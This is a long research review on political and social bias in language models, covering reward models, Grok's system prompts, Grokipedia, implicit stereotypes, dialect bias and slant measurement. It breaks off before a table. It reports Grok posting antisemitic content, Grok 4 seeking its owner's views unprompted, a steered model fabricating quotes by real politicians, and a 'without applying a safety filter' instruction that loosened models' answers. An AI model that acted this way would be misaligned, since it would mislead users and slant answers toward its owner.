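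The researchers began with three publicly available reward models that other developers had trained on human preferences. All three scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones. That could reflect the raters' politics, so the researchers then tried to remove opinion by training their own reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used four collections of facts: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and obvious everyday facts. They trained three sizes of the Pythia model on each collection. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored the left-leaning statements higher, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

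Fulay and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the lean. The first was that the facts were political. Only about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others had political content, and the team had removed the political items it found before training the models. The second was that false statements and right-leaning ones might share some feature of style, such as more use of "not". If so, a simple program that only counts short sequences of words should show the same lean. It did for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections, so style probably isn't the main cause.

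The results by topic don't fit well with another possible explanation, that left-leaning statements are true more often. If accuracy were driving the scores, the preference for left-leaning statements should have been especially strong on climate change, where the scientific evidence is so one-sided. But the study's regression coefficients, added together, show that the truth-trained models preferred the left-leaning statements by only 0.07 points on climate change, compared with 0.23 on labour unions. On the death penalty, which is largely a dispute about values, they preferred the right-leaning statements by 0.15 points.

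The test statements could also explain the left-leaning scores. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more convincing or more like the true statements in the training data. If so, even a reward model with no political preference could score as left-leaning.

Engineers build a reward model by retraining an existing language model to give scores, so the lean could instead come from Pythia itself. Ceron and colleagues found that Pythia's pretraining text leans left. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned about politicised topics in pretraining, but they leave the cause open.

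### What reward models keep from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models inherit values from the language models they are built on. They asked ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama, questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then recorded the score each model gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. One developer had trained two of the models on the same preferences, but the version built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the version built on Llama to forms of "Freedom".

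The rest of the ten showed the same difference. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "friends". The averages differed by about 0.4 of the usual spread (an effect size of 0.40 to 0.43). The base models already differed in the same way before preference training.

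To rule out other causes, the team trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs of answers or more made the gap small, but a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training. Two other reward models, trained by a method designed to preserve more of the base model, still had a large gap between them after more than 630,000 pairs.

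These differences are about values, not party politics. Psychologists often link care and fairness with the left, and loyalty, authority and sanctity with the right. The Llama-based models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, so neither group matches one political side. Christian and colleagues believe that pretraining explains bias in reward models. This is also a plausible explanation for the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found, but it still needs a direct test.

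The base model can influence the finished chatbot twice. In theory, reward training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts, and ∝ means "in proportion to". Suppose a base model answers "Love" twice as often as "Freedom". If the reward model scores "Freedom" one point higher and β is 1, the odds of "Freedom" over "Love" rise by a factor of about 2.7, and "Freedom" becomes the more common answer. The base model supplies the starting probabilities, and its values also affect the rewards if the engineers built the reward model from it.

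Developers therefore have only partial control over a model's politics. A company that does its own pretraining can change the training text, the ratings used in fine-tuning, or both. A small company that downloads a base model has to accept the values it starts with, and may not have enough ratings to override them. In both cases, training a model for a goal that sounds neutral, such as truthfulness, may also change its politics.

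### Grok's instructions in July 2025

Developers can change a model's behaviour fastest through its system prompt, because editing the prompt requires no training. xAI changed Grok's several times in the summer of 2025. Musk had complained that the chatbot was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly, PolitiFact reports. Within days, the company had added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as Grok could substantiate them.

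Some users soon noticed a shift to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes an answer in which Grok said that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Then Grok began posting antisemitic messages on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

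Many people concluded that this one sentence had caused the posts. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI instead said that a software update on the night of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions about how to interpret users' posts, and that these were active for 16 hours. Musk also said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. With so many changes in a few days, outsiders can't tell which instruction caused the posts.

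The New York Times ran a more careful test, putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes the method. By 11 July, updates to the prompts had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

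This is better evidence than the posts on X because the questions stayed the same while the instructions changed. It shows that a few lines of text can shift a model's politics within days. It also shows that such instructions are imprecise, since Musk wanted a less "woke" chatbot but got one that had moved left on many social questions.

A system prompt can also fail to fully override what a model has already learned. Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer "as neutrally as possible regardless of countries involved". On the question of who had acted more justifiably, the average odds in China's favour fell from about 22:1 to about 4:1.

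Models can defer to their owner without being instructed to. Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, searched for Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, though its system prompt did not include an instruction to do so. The programmer Simon Willison thought this was most likely because the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. The company later said it had stopped the searches.

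### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of hundreds of thousands of articles written by Grok. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, presented it as a remedy for left-wing bias in Wikipedia. Some of its articles differ little from Wikipedia's, while others are further to the right.

Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared 17,790 pairs of articles on the same subjects, taken from Wikipedia's most-edited pages. They scored each article by the political leaning of the news outlets it cited. The sources tended to shift to the right in articles that Grokipedia had rewritten, although they still leaned left overall, and hardly changed in articles that stayed close to Wikipedia's text. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026), in the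 version published in the journal PNAS, about 66% of the articles were extensively rewritten, and the shift was consistent only in religion, history, and literature and art.

A list of sources is only a rough guide to an article's slant, since a writer can cite a left-leaning newspaper in order to criticise it. Vlahos and colleagues looked at the text itself, using Claude, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek to grade 1,394 pairs of articles about government members from around the world. Together, the models rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles and 30% of the Wikipedia articles as biased for or against the person. Even Grok rated Grokipedia as slightly less neutral. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 2 is the most biased, its ratings averaged 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia.

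Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay and transgender equality. Wikipedia's articles slightly favoured politicians from pro-equality parties and showed no significant tilt on economics. Nobody has checked these favourability grades against human readers' judgments, and the ideology scores describe parties, so they may not fit every politician.

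Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, focused on American politicians. They used a program that estimates from each sentence whether its writer supports conservatives or liberals. Wikipedia says that the Ohio governor Mike DeWine signed a bill restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling DeWine "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the program rates the writer of that sentence as almost certain to support conservatives.

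In February 2026, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia. Among Democrats, 53% did, and the average shift was close to zero. To find out why, Koch and Posztos compared the November versions with politicians' voting records in Congress, scored from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The average shift followed a straight line:

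shift to the right = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score

By this formula, the biography of a Republican with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right. The biography of a Democrat at −0.3 doesn't move, and that of a more liberal Democrat at −0.6 moves 0.07 to the left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates the differences between politicians instead of favouring a party. That is mostly fair, but the biography of a politician exactly in the middle would also move 0.067 to the right. Across all 98,013 biographies that the researchers could match, most of them not of American politicians, the average shift was only 0.002, so the rightward shift isn't a general feature of Grokipedia's style.

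The program can't distinguish a writer who supports a politician's views from one who describes them. A neutral article could therefore look more conservative because it describes a conservative's positions in more detail. But the pattern held among the third of pairs closest in length, so article length alone doesn't explain it.

Koch and Posztos also looked for signs of Musk's personal preferences. They compared 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 with 31 in similarly contested races where it had not. The first group's biographies moved 0.172 to the right and the second group's 0.156, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may simply write about each politician the way their supporters would. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that xAI made a deliberate decision, at least in choosing sources, but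 they can't test this because the company hasn't published the prompts and settings it used to write the articles.

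## How indirect cues bring out stereotypes

GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with the statement that women are bad at managing people, but it can still follow the stereotype when asked indirectly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) told it that a married couple, Julia and Ben, were running one workshop on weddings and another on management, and asked who should lead which. It tended to give the management workshop to Ben.

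Researchers call a link between a group and a trait explicit if a model states it when asked, and implicit if the model denies it when asked but shows it in its choices. In people, "implicit" usually refers to fast, automatic thinking. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* that for language models the word mainly describes how researchers measured the link. It doesn't imply that the model has a hidden belief.

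Post-training probably explains the gap. It teaches a model to reject obviously racist or sexist statements, but raters can only correct answers they recognise as biased. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) note in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that common preference datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally. Associations learned in pretraining can therefore survive, and a name, dialect or writing style can bring them out.

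### Word lists and workshops

Bai and colleagues adapted the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure how quickly people sort words when a group and a trait share the same key. Reaction times make little sense for a chatbot, so the researchers counted its choices instead. In one version, they gave GPT-4 a shuffled list of 14 school subjects and asked it to write "boy" or "girl" after each. It wrote "girl" after seven subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and "boy" after the other seven, five of them sciences. The score adds those two shares and subtracts 1:

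5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, 0 means no pattern, and −1 means every choice goes against it. One list is weak evidence, since GPT-4 also assigned chemistry to "girl" and history to "boy". The researchers therefore ran about 33,600 prompts on eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and several versions of Llama 2. They tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found consistent associations for 19. The exceptions were names of Asian and Hispanic origin. On sexual orientation, the models' associations favoured gay people.

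The researchers then turned the same word pairs into decisions, such as the one about Julia and Ben. The models again favoured the stereotyped choice on average, though less strongly than in the word lists. The models refused about 20% of the decision questions but none of the word lists, which fits the idea that post-training works best on situations that look sensitive.

Bai and colleagues found less bias when they asked about one person at a time. GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science, compared with 100% for humanities. When it has to divide the two subjects between a boy and a girl, it can't recommend both to the girl, so even a slight preference can settle the choice every time, just as greedy decoding can turn a 60–40 split into 100–0. Forced-choice tests therefore show the direction of an association better than its strength, although employers who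 use a model to rank applicants also force it to choose.

GPT-4's word lists also predicted its decisions. The odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list was already in its context when it made the decision. The decision also reused the list's theme, as the researchers acknowledge. The link between a word list and an ordinary hiring task could be much weaker.

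### What newer models do

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated the word-list test on models from 2024 and 2025, using the 15 stereotypes that had produced consistent bias in the original study. They ran the test with and without "reasoning", in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

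| Developer | Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Without reasoning, all the models still showed clear associations. Reasoning removed about two-thirds of the bias in the OpenAI and Anthropic models and almost none in the others. The Anthropic result is cleaner because it compares the same model with and without reasoning, while the OpenAI result compares GPT-4.1 with o3, which differ in other ways too.

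Reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "cause", which often comes before words like "damage". Reasoning did not reduce those associations. It may instead let the model detect that a list is about a stereotype, after which its post-training takes effect.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found more direct evidence for this by comparing Llama 3 70B before and after post-training. They asked each version whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and negative words, and then had it pair the words itself. Agreement with the statements fell from 49.6% before post-training, which may be little more than guessing, to 8.1% after. But in the pairing task, the share of stereotyped answers rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an even split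 would be 50%.

The post-trained model was treating "black" and "white" as colours. Telling it that the words were colours made almost no difference, with 93.6% of its pairings still stereotyped. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the share fell to 38.5%, so the negative words went slightly more often to the white-sounding names. The researchers then trained a smaller Llama 3 model to read "black" and "white" as races, and its stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 42.4%.

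This explains how a correction can fail when the model doesn't internally represent a question as being about race. It also weakens one of the most striking results from Bai and colleagues, in which GPT-4 gave all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive words to "white", since some of those answers may be about colours. Sun and colleagues still count such answers as biased because a reader could take them as racial.

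The size of the effect varies a lot between models. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a medical study that ran the word-list test 12,000 times, found an average score of 0.38, with DeepSeek-Chat at 0.47 and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B at 0.22. The study suggests that more capable models learn deeper stereotypes, but a very small model might also score closer to zero because it follows the instructions less consistently. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (Cohen and Kincaid, 2026) found that models differ in whether they show such associations at all.

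### Dialect as a cue

Hofmann and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on dialect, using GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English. For example, the translation of "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" begins "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked the models what kind of person would say each version. They also used unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but more realistic, and reported the results from both sets together.

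The models linked African American English to words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "dirty", and matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. The trials are unrealistic, but they isolate the effect of dialect when the two tweets being compared mean the same thing. The researchers also tested other dialects and texts with errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing couldn't explain the results.

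When asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave only positive words, such as "brilliant". To see the effect of post-training, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which had no training on human preferences. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the direct answers was 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for GPT-3.5. The words that the two models linked to African American English scored −1.15 and −1.03 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

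Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets to test three more recent models, Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, the bias was still there but mostly small to moderate. The gap was 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations (d) for "articulate" and under 0.2 for "determined". The bias grew when both versions appeared together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3.

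The largest gaps were for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication. Those words can describe writing as well as people, and the researchers asked the models to rate the tweet, not its writer. A model might call a tweet unsophisticated because it is informal. That makes the result a little less worrying than a judgement about the writer's character would be, although the ratings for intelligence and politeness also favoured standard English.

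The two studies got different results when they made the cue explicit. Hofmann and colleagues got more favourable answers when they asked about African Americans openly. Kondapally and colleagues often found more bias after adding a label that named the dialect, especially in side-by-side comparisons, although the label reduced the gap for Llama and DeepSeek when they rated tweets one at a time. Post-training may have taught the models to be careful about African Americans as a group but not about African American English.

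Oldenhof and colleagues tested a range of models on Straattaal, a Dutch street variety that borrows words from Sranan, Papiamento, English and the heritage languages of Moroccan migrants. The models associated Straattaal with people with a migration background, and larger and newer models did so more strongly. Dutch speakers showed the same association in a reaction-time test. The models also expressed it when asked directly, so it was not covert, and it has a factual basis because Straattaal emerged among migrants and their neighbours. The association becomes harmful if a model attaches other traits to it. Oldenhof and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bui and others in which models associated speakers of German dialects with being uneducated or careless, and made different choices about them in simulated hiring.

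### Does asking in another language reveal a stereotype?

Löhr and colleagues, whose Political Compass scores for eight models appeared earlier, also compared personas with languages. In one condition, they told the models in English to answer as, for example, a "French speaking person". In another, they gave them the questionnaire in French, with no persona. They did the same for Italian, German, Polish, Czech and Spanish. Averaging the size of all the published shifts, whatever their direction, gives these figures on a scale from −1 to 1:

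| What changed | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|
| Persona with a gender, ethnicity or country | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Persona who speaks another language | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Questions in that language | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Language therefore had the largest effect on average, though Llama-4 shifted slightly less when the language changed than under the matching personas. A single changed answer moves the economic score by at least 0.08, so a shift of 0.19 amounts to only about two answers.

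Löhr and colleagues call the language shifts implicit stereotypes. On that view, a question in French leads the model to answer as it expects a French person would, even though the user hasn't asked for a French person's opinion. The shifts have two other plausible explanations. A translated statement may be slightly stronger or weaker than the English one, and annotators checked only some of the translations. The model may also have learned different politics from its French training text, as Waight and colleagues found for languages dominated by state media.

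In the published scores, all eight models moved in the authoritarian direction on social questions when they answered in Czech. When told in English to answer as a Czech speaker, four moved that way and four the opposite way. Post-training might suppress a stereotype when the persona is stated openly, which would explain a smaller shift, but it doesn't easily explain a shift in the opposite direction. A quirk in the Czech translation would affect all eight models alike, and so might the Czech text they all learned from. Either explanation seems more likely here than a shared stereotype of Czechs.

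Stereotyping is a more plausible explanation for GPT-4.1-mini's results. Its answers shifted in the authoritarian direction in all six languages, by 0.34 to 0.64, and for all six matching personas, by 0.26 to 0.64. The persona prompts were in English, so translation can't explain the persona shifts. But the model hardly distinguished between the six groups, and Löhr and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned a general picture of Europeans.

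Researchers could separate the explanations by having several translators work independently and checking whether the shift remains. They could also ask a model in Czech to answer as an American. If its answers still shifted in the authoritarian direction, the cause would probably be the language or the text the model learned it from, not an assumption about who is asking.

### A partisan direction inside one model

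The tests above infer associations from a model's answers. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, looked for an association inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model that processes text in 32 stages called layers. Each layer represents the text so far as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fed the model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and recorded the numbers at every layer.

Tam then trained a simple program, called a probe, to tell Republican tweets from Democratic ones using only those numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until Republican tweets tend to get high totals and Democratic tweets low ones. The weights define a direction, and shifting the model's numbers along it raises the text's total, so the probe rates the text as more Republican. Shifting them the opposite way makes the rating more Democratic.

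Researchers measure how well this works with the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen Republican tweet a higher total than a randomly chosen Democratic one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the first five layers, the AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70. By layer 18 it reached 0.945, or 0.935 when Tam tested the probe on tweets it hadn't trained on.

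When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet came from, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam concludes that the model holds much more partisan information than its answers show. That is plausible, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the probe's. The probe was trained on thousands of labelled tweets and only had to rank pairs, while the model had to name a party for every tweet, including ones with no political content, such as a senator's holiday greetings.

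A probe can also find information that a model never uses. Tam therefore changed the numbers at layer 18 while the model completed 150 sentences, pushing them along the direction by 15% to 30% of their overall size. When pushed towards the Democrats, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer and more effective health system. When pushed towards the Republicans, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed this to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman. Tam could find no source for this or similar quotations, which the model had invented and attributed to real people from the matching side.

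The direction also affected the model's answers to some questions that don't mention politics. When asked for the best places to move to in the US, the model suggested Austin and Portland after a push to the left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha after a push to the right. Tam reports no effect on answers to questions about cars and home energy.

Pushing the model left or right did not simply switch it between the two parties' positions. It opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it. A push to the right also made it describe the expansion of the Supreme Court as "a power grab by Trump", which is not a typical Republican position.

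Tam also removed the direction by cancelling the part of the numbers that lay along it. The model then completed "Bernie Sanders represents" with a plain description of his job. But it still wrote that Medicare for All was "a step back for patient care" and that repealing Obamacare would cause a public health crisis. Tam suggests that other directions may also carry partisan information, or that later layers may restore the information removed at layer 18. The published examples don't include answers from the unmodified model, so readers can't see how much the removal changed the output.

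An experiment on one model can show that such a direction is possible, but not that it is common. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Tam acknowledges that larger or newer models may spread the same information across several layers or resist this kind of change. The direction also captures whatever separates the tweets of Republican and Democratic politicians, which could include their favourite topics as well as their ideology.

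Tam also argues that the model works out a user's party and adjusts its answers to match. The experiment didn't test this, because Tam changed the model's numbers directly, without using any user's writing. A direct test would be to ask the model the same neutral question in the style of each party's supporters and check whether the numbers move far enough along the direction to change the answer.

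## Measuring a model's political slant

Most tests of political slant use only a model's answers. The researcher gives the model questions or tasks, scores each answer, and compares the result with a baseline such as voters or parties. Some tasks are much closer to ordinary use than others. The same model can look clearly left-wing in one test and close to neutral in another.

### Fixed questionnaires

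The simplest method is to give the model a questionnaire written for people. The Political Compass, which Feng et al. and Löhr et al. both used, has 62 statements. The respondent has to strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one. The website combines the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian), but it doesn't publish the formula.

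Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked out the scoring formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers and recording the scores. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score and one affects neither. Changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the score by 1.11 points on average, compared with 0.47 for a social answer. Changing two answers can therefore shift a model's economic score by more than two points.

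Models usually score as left-libertarian on political questionnaires. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave 26 models three questionnaires, ten times each. About 96% of the models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, and none fell in either of the right-wing quarters. The scores barely changed from one run to the next, but the researchers used a standard prompt throughout, so the results don't show whether different wording would change the answers.

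The same study casts doubt on what the social score measures. A person can hold traditional views about culture without wanting a powerful state, and a questionnaire called SapplyValues scores the two separately. Across the models, the Political Compass social score had almost no correlation with SapplyValues' authority score (0.05), but a fairly strong negative correlation with its score for cultural progressivism (−0.64). A model that looks "libertarian" on the Political Compass may simply be culturally progressive.

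A score near zero is also easy to misread. The midpoint isn't the position of the average voter in any country, and the statements have hardly changed since 2001. A model that answers at random will also score about zero. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest Gemma 3 model gave a libertarian-left answer to 50% of the statements, exactly the rate expected by chance, while the largest did so for about 70%. The small model is probably not responding to the content of the statements at all, even though its score looks centrist. It is therefore hard to say that models become more left-wing as they grow, since the larger ones may just be better at answering the questions.

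### How wording and format move the scores

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known critique of these tests. According to *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026), it showed that slightly rephrasing a statement can change a model's answer. It also criticised fixed answer choices for hiding how strongly a model prefers one answer.

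Later work found the same problem with other questions. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. Eight of the nine usually sided with India over Kashmir, but seven of those eight took the opposite side in at least one of three wordings. The researchers also reversed questions, added arguments and translated the prompts. Positions stayed the same throughout in only 118 of 216 model-issue pairs. Translation had the largest effect, and models tended to support the side whose language the question was in. All nine models consistently called the 2017 blockade of Qatar unjustified.

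Debevc and colleagues measured these effects more systematically, testing each version of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and other details. Models sometimes favour whichever option comes first. If that option is "strongly disagree" and a model always picks it, the model scores 4.36 on the authoritarian side, regardless of the statements' content. The researchers reversed the options and their labels so that such response patterns would cancel out.

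Even with that precaution, the choice of language often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Some instructions had larger effects. One told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this instruction moved the social score in the authoritarian direction in all 12 versions tested, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. For example, it made models much more willing to agree with a statement about racial superiority. A half-point gap between two models therefore means little if researchers tested them in different ways.

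A model's score can also move towards the centre mainly because it agrees or disagrees less strongly, even if it changes sides on few statements. When told to answer as a centrist, the largest Gemma 3 model chose a "strongly" option for 21% of the economic statements, down from 61%. The share of its economic answers that pointed left fell only from 71% to 64%.

The larger models' average scores across all these variations were still on the libertarian left, so the direction of their lean is more trustworthy than the exact score.

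### Matching answers to opinion polls

Another method is to ask a model questions from an opinion poll and compare its answers with those of real people. The researcher gets a distribution of answers to each question by asking it many times or by reading the probability that the model gives each option.

One way to compare two spreads is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move to turn one spread into the other. Suppose a poll asks whether the government should do more to reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These made-up figures show the calculation:

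| Answer | Public | Model | Public, running total | Model, running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 85% | 70% | 0.15 |
| 5 | 15% | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Each gap is the share of answers that has to cross from that option to the next. Adding them up gives the distance:

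0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.75

The public's answers would have to move up an average of three-quarters of a step to match the model's. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 4 when one consists entirely of 1s and the other entirely of 5s.

Comparing averages would give the same figure here, but it can miss differences. If half the public answers 1 and half answers 5, the average is 3. A model that always answers 3 has the same average, but its Wasserstein distance from the public is 2, because every answer has to move two steps. This matters for chatbots, which often take a middle position on questions that divide people.

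The distance has no direction, so on its own it can't show that a model leans left. Researchers can find the direction by calculating the distance to each party's voters separately. A model that is 0.4 from Democrats and 1.3 from Republicans answers more like a Democrat.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, put US survey questions from the American National Election Studies and the Pew Research Center to 43 models from the US, Europe, China and the Middle East. They used a different score, which combines the direction of a model's answers with their consistency. Most models leaned left or centre-left, and neither size nor open release strongly predicted a model's slant. But poll questions have the same weakness as questionnaires, because the model still has to pick from a list.

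### Matching votes in parliament

A questionnaire has a few dozen statements, and its results depend on who chose them. Researchers can instead compare models with parties using parliamentary votes, which cover thousands of proposals and are on record for each party. Chen and colleagues collected 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They removed each motion's introduction, which often argues for the motion, and told each model to vote "for" or "against", with "abstain" as a third option in Spain. They counted how often each model voted the same way as each party.

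In all three countries, the models' votes agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with parties on the right, such as the Dutch PVV, Norway's Progress Party and Spain's Vox. When the researchers reworded the instructions in several ways in Dutch and Norwegian, small models' votes sometimes changed, but the overall pattern held. The models are all fairly old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small versions of Llama and Mistral, so the study can't show how today's chatbots would vote.

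A model's votes can match a party's without reflecting that party's ideology. Some models might vote "for" nearly every motion, and they would then match the parties that support the most motions, regardless of what those motions propose.

Chen and colleagues also estimated the models' political positions on the same scales as the parties'. They derived a formula relating the parties' votes to the positions that political scientists assign them in the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, then applied it to the models' votes. In the Netherlands, the models scored about 4 to 6 on economics and 5 to 6 on social issues, on a scale from 0 (left or progressive) to 10 (right or traditional). The progressive Dutch parties scored around 1 or 2 on social issues. The researchers describe the models as liberal and progressive overall, but these Dutch scores are in the middle of the scale, which could reflect moderate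 views or an inconsistent mixture of left- and right-wing votes.

A further experiment tested whether a party's name changes a model's vote. The researchers presented the same motion as coming from each party in turn, and calculated:

change in support = share of motions supported with the party's name − share supported without it

If a model supports 60% of motions with no name attached and 50% when told that Vox proposed them, the score is −10 percentage points. Most models became less supportive when a motion was attributed to a right-wing party, and GPT-4o mini did so in all three countries. Left-wing names raised support less consistently than right-wing names lowered it. Some exceptions had little to do with ideology. For example, a small Mistral model became less supportive of motions attributed to nearly every Norwegian party.

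Because the text of the motion stayed the same, the sponsor's name must have caused the change. The model may be using the name as a clue to what a vague motion would mean in practice, rather than simply being hostile to the sponsor. But a user who asks a chatbot to assess a proposal could still get a different answer if they mention who proposed it.

### Writing tasks and the Swedish election

People are more likely to ask a chatbot for a speech, an essay or a social media post than to ask it to vote on a motion. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2026) therefore built *IssueBench*, a collection of 2.49 million English prompts based on requests from real users. *IssueBench* scores a model by which side its text supports, without asking the model to state an opinion.

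In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted this method for Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. The team, led by Chalmers University of Technology, tested six models on 107 political issues, most of them from websites that match voters with parties. For every issue, they gave each model 77 writing tasks in Swedish, such as a policy brief or an Instagram caption. Each prompt had three versions: one with no added judgement, one that called the proposal a good idea and one that called it a bad idea. The models produced 148,302 responses, 146,350 of them usable.

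Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each text from 2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against). Averaging the grades gives a model's position on an issue. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok wrote 11 texts entirely in favour, one mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. It refused three times, and refusals don't count towards the average:

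(11 × 2 + 1 × 1 + 25 × 0 − 17 × 1 − 20 × 2) / 74 = −0.46

The researchers then measured the average gap between each model's positions and each party's on 97 of the issues. A smaller number means a closer match. The table gives the results for the Social Democrats (centre-left), the Moderates (centre-right) and the Sweden Democrats (nationalist right), along with the number of issues on which at least half of a model's texts were neutral:

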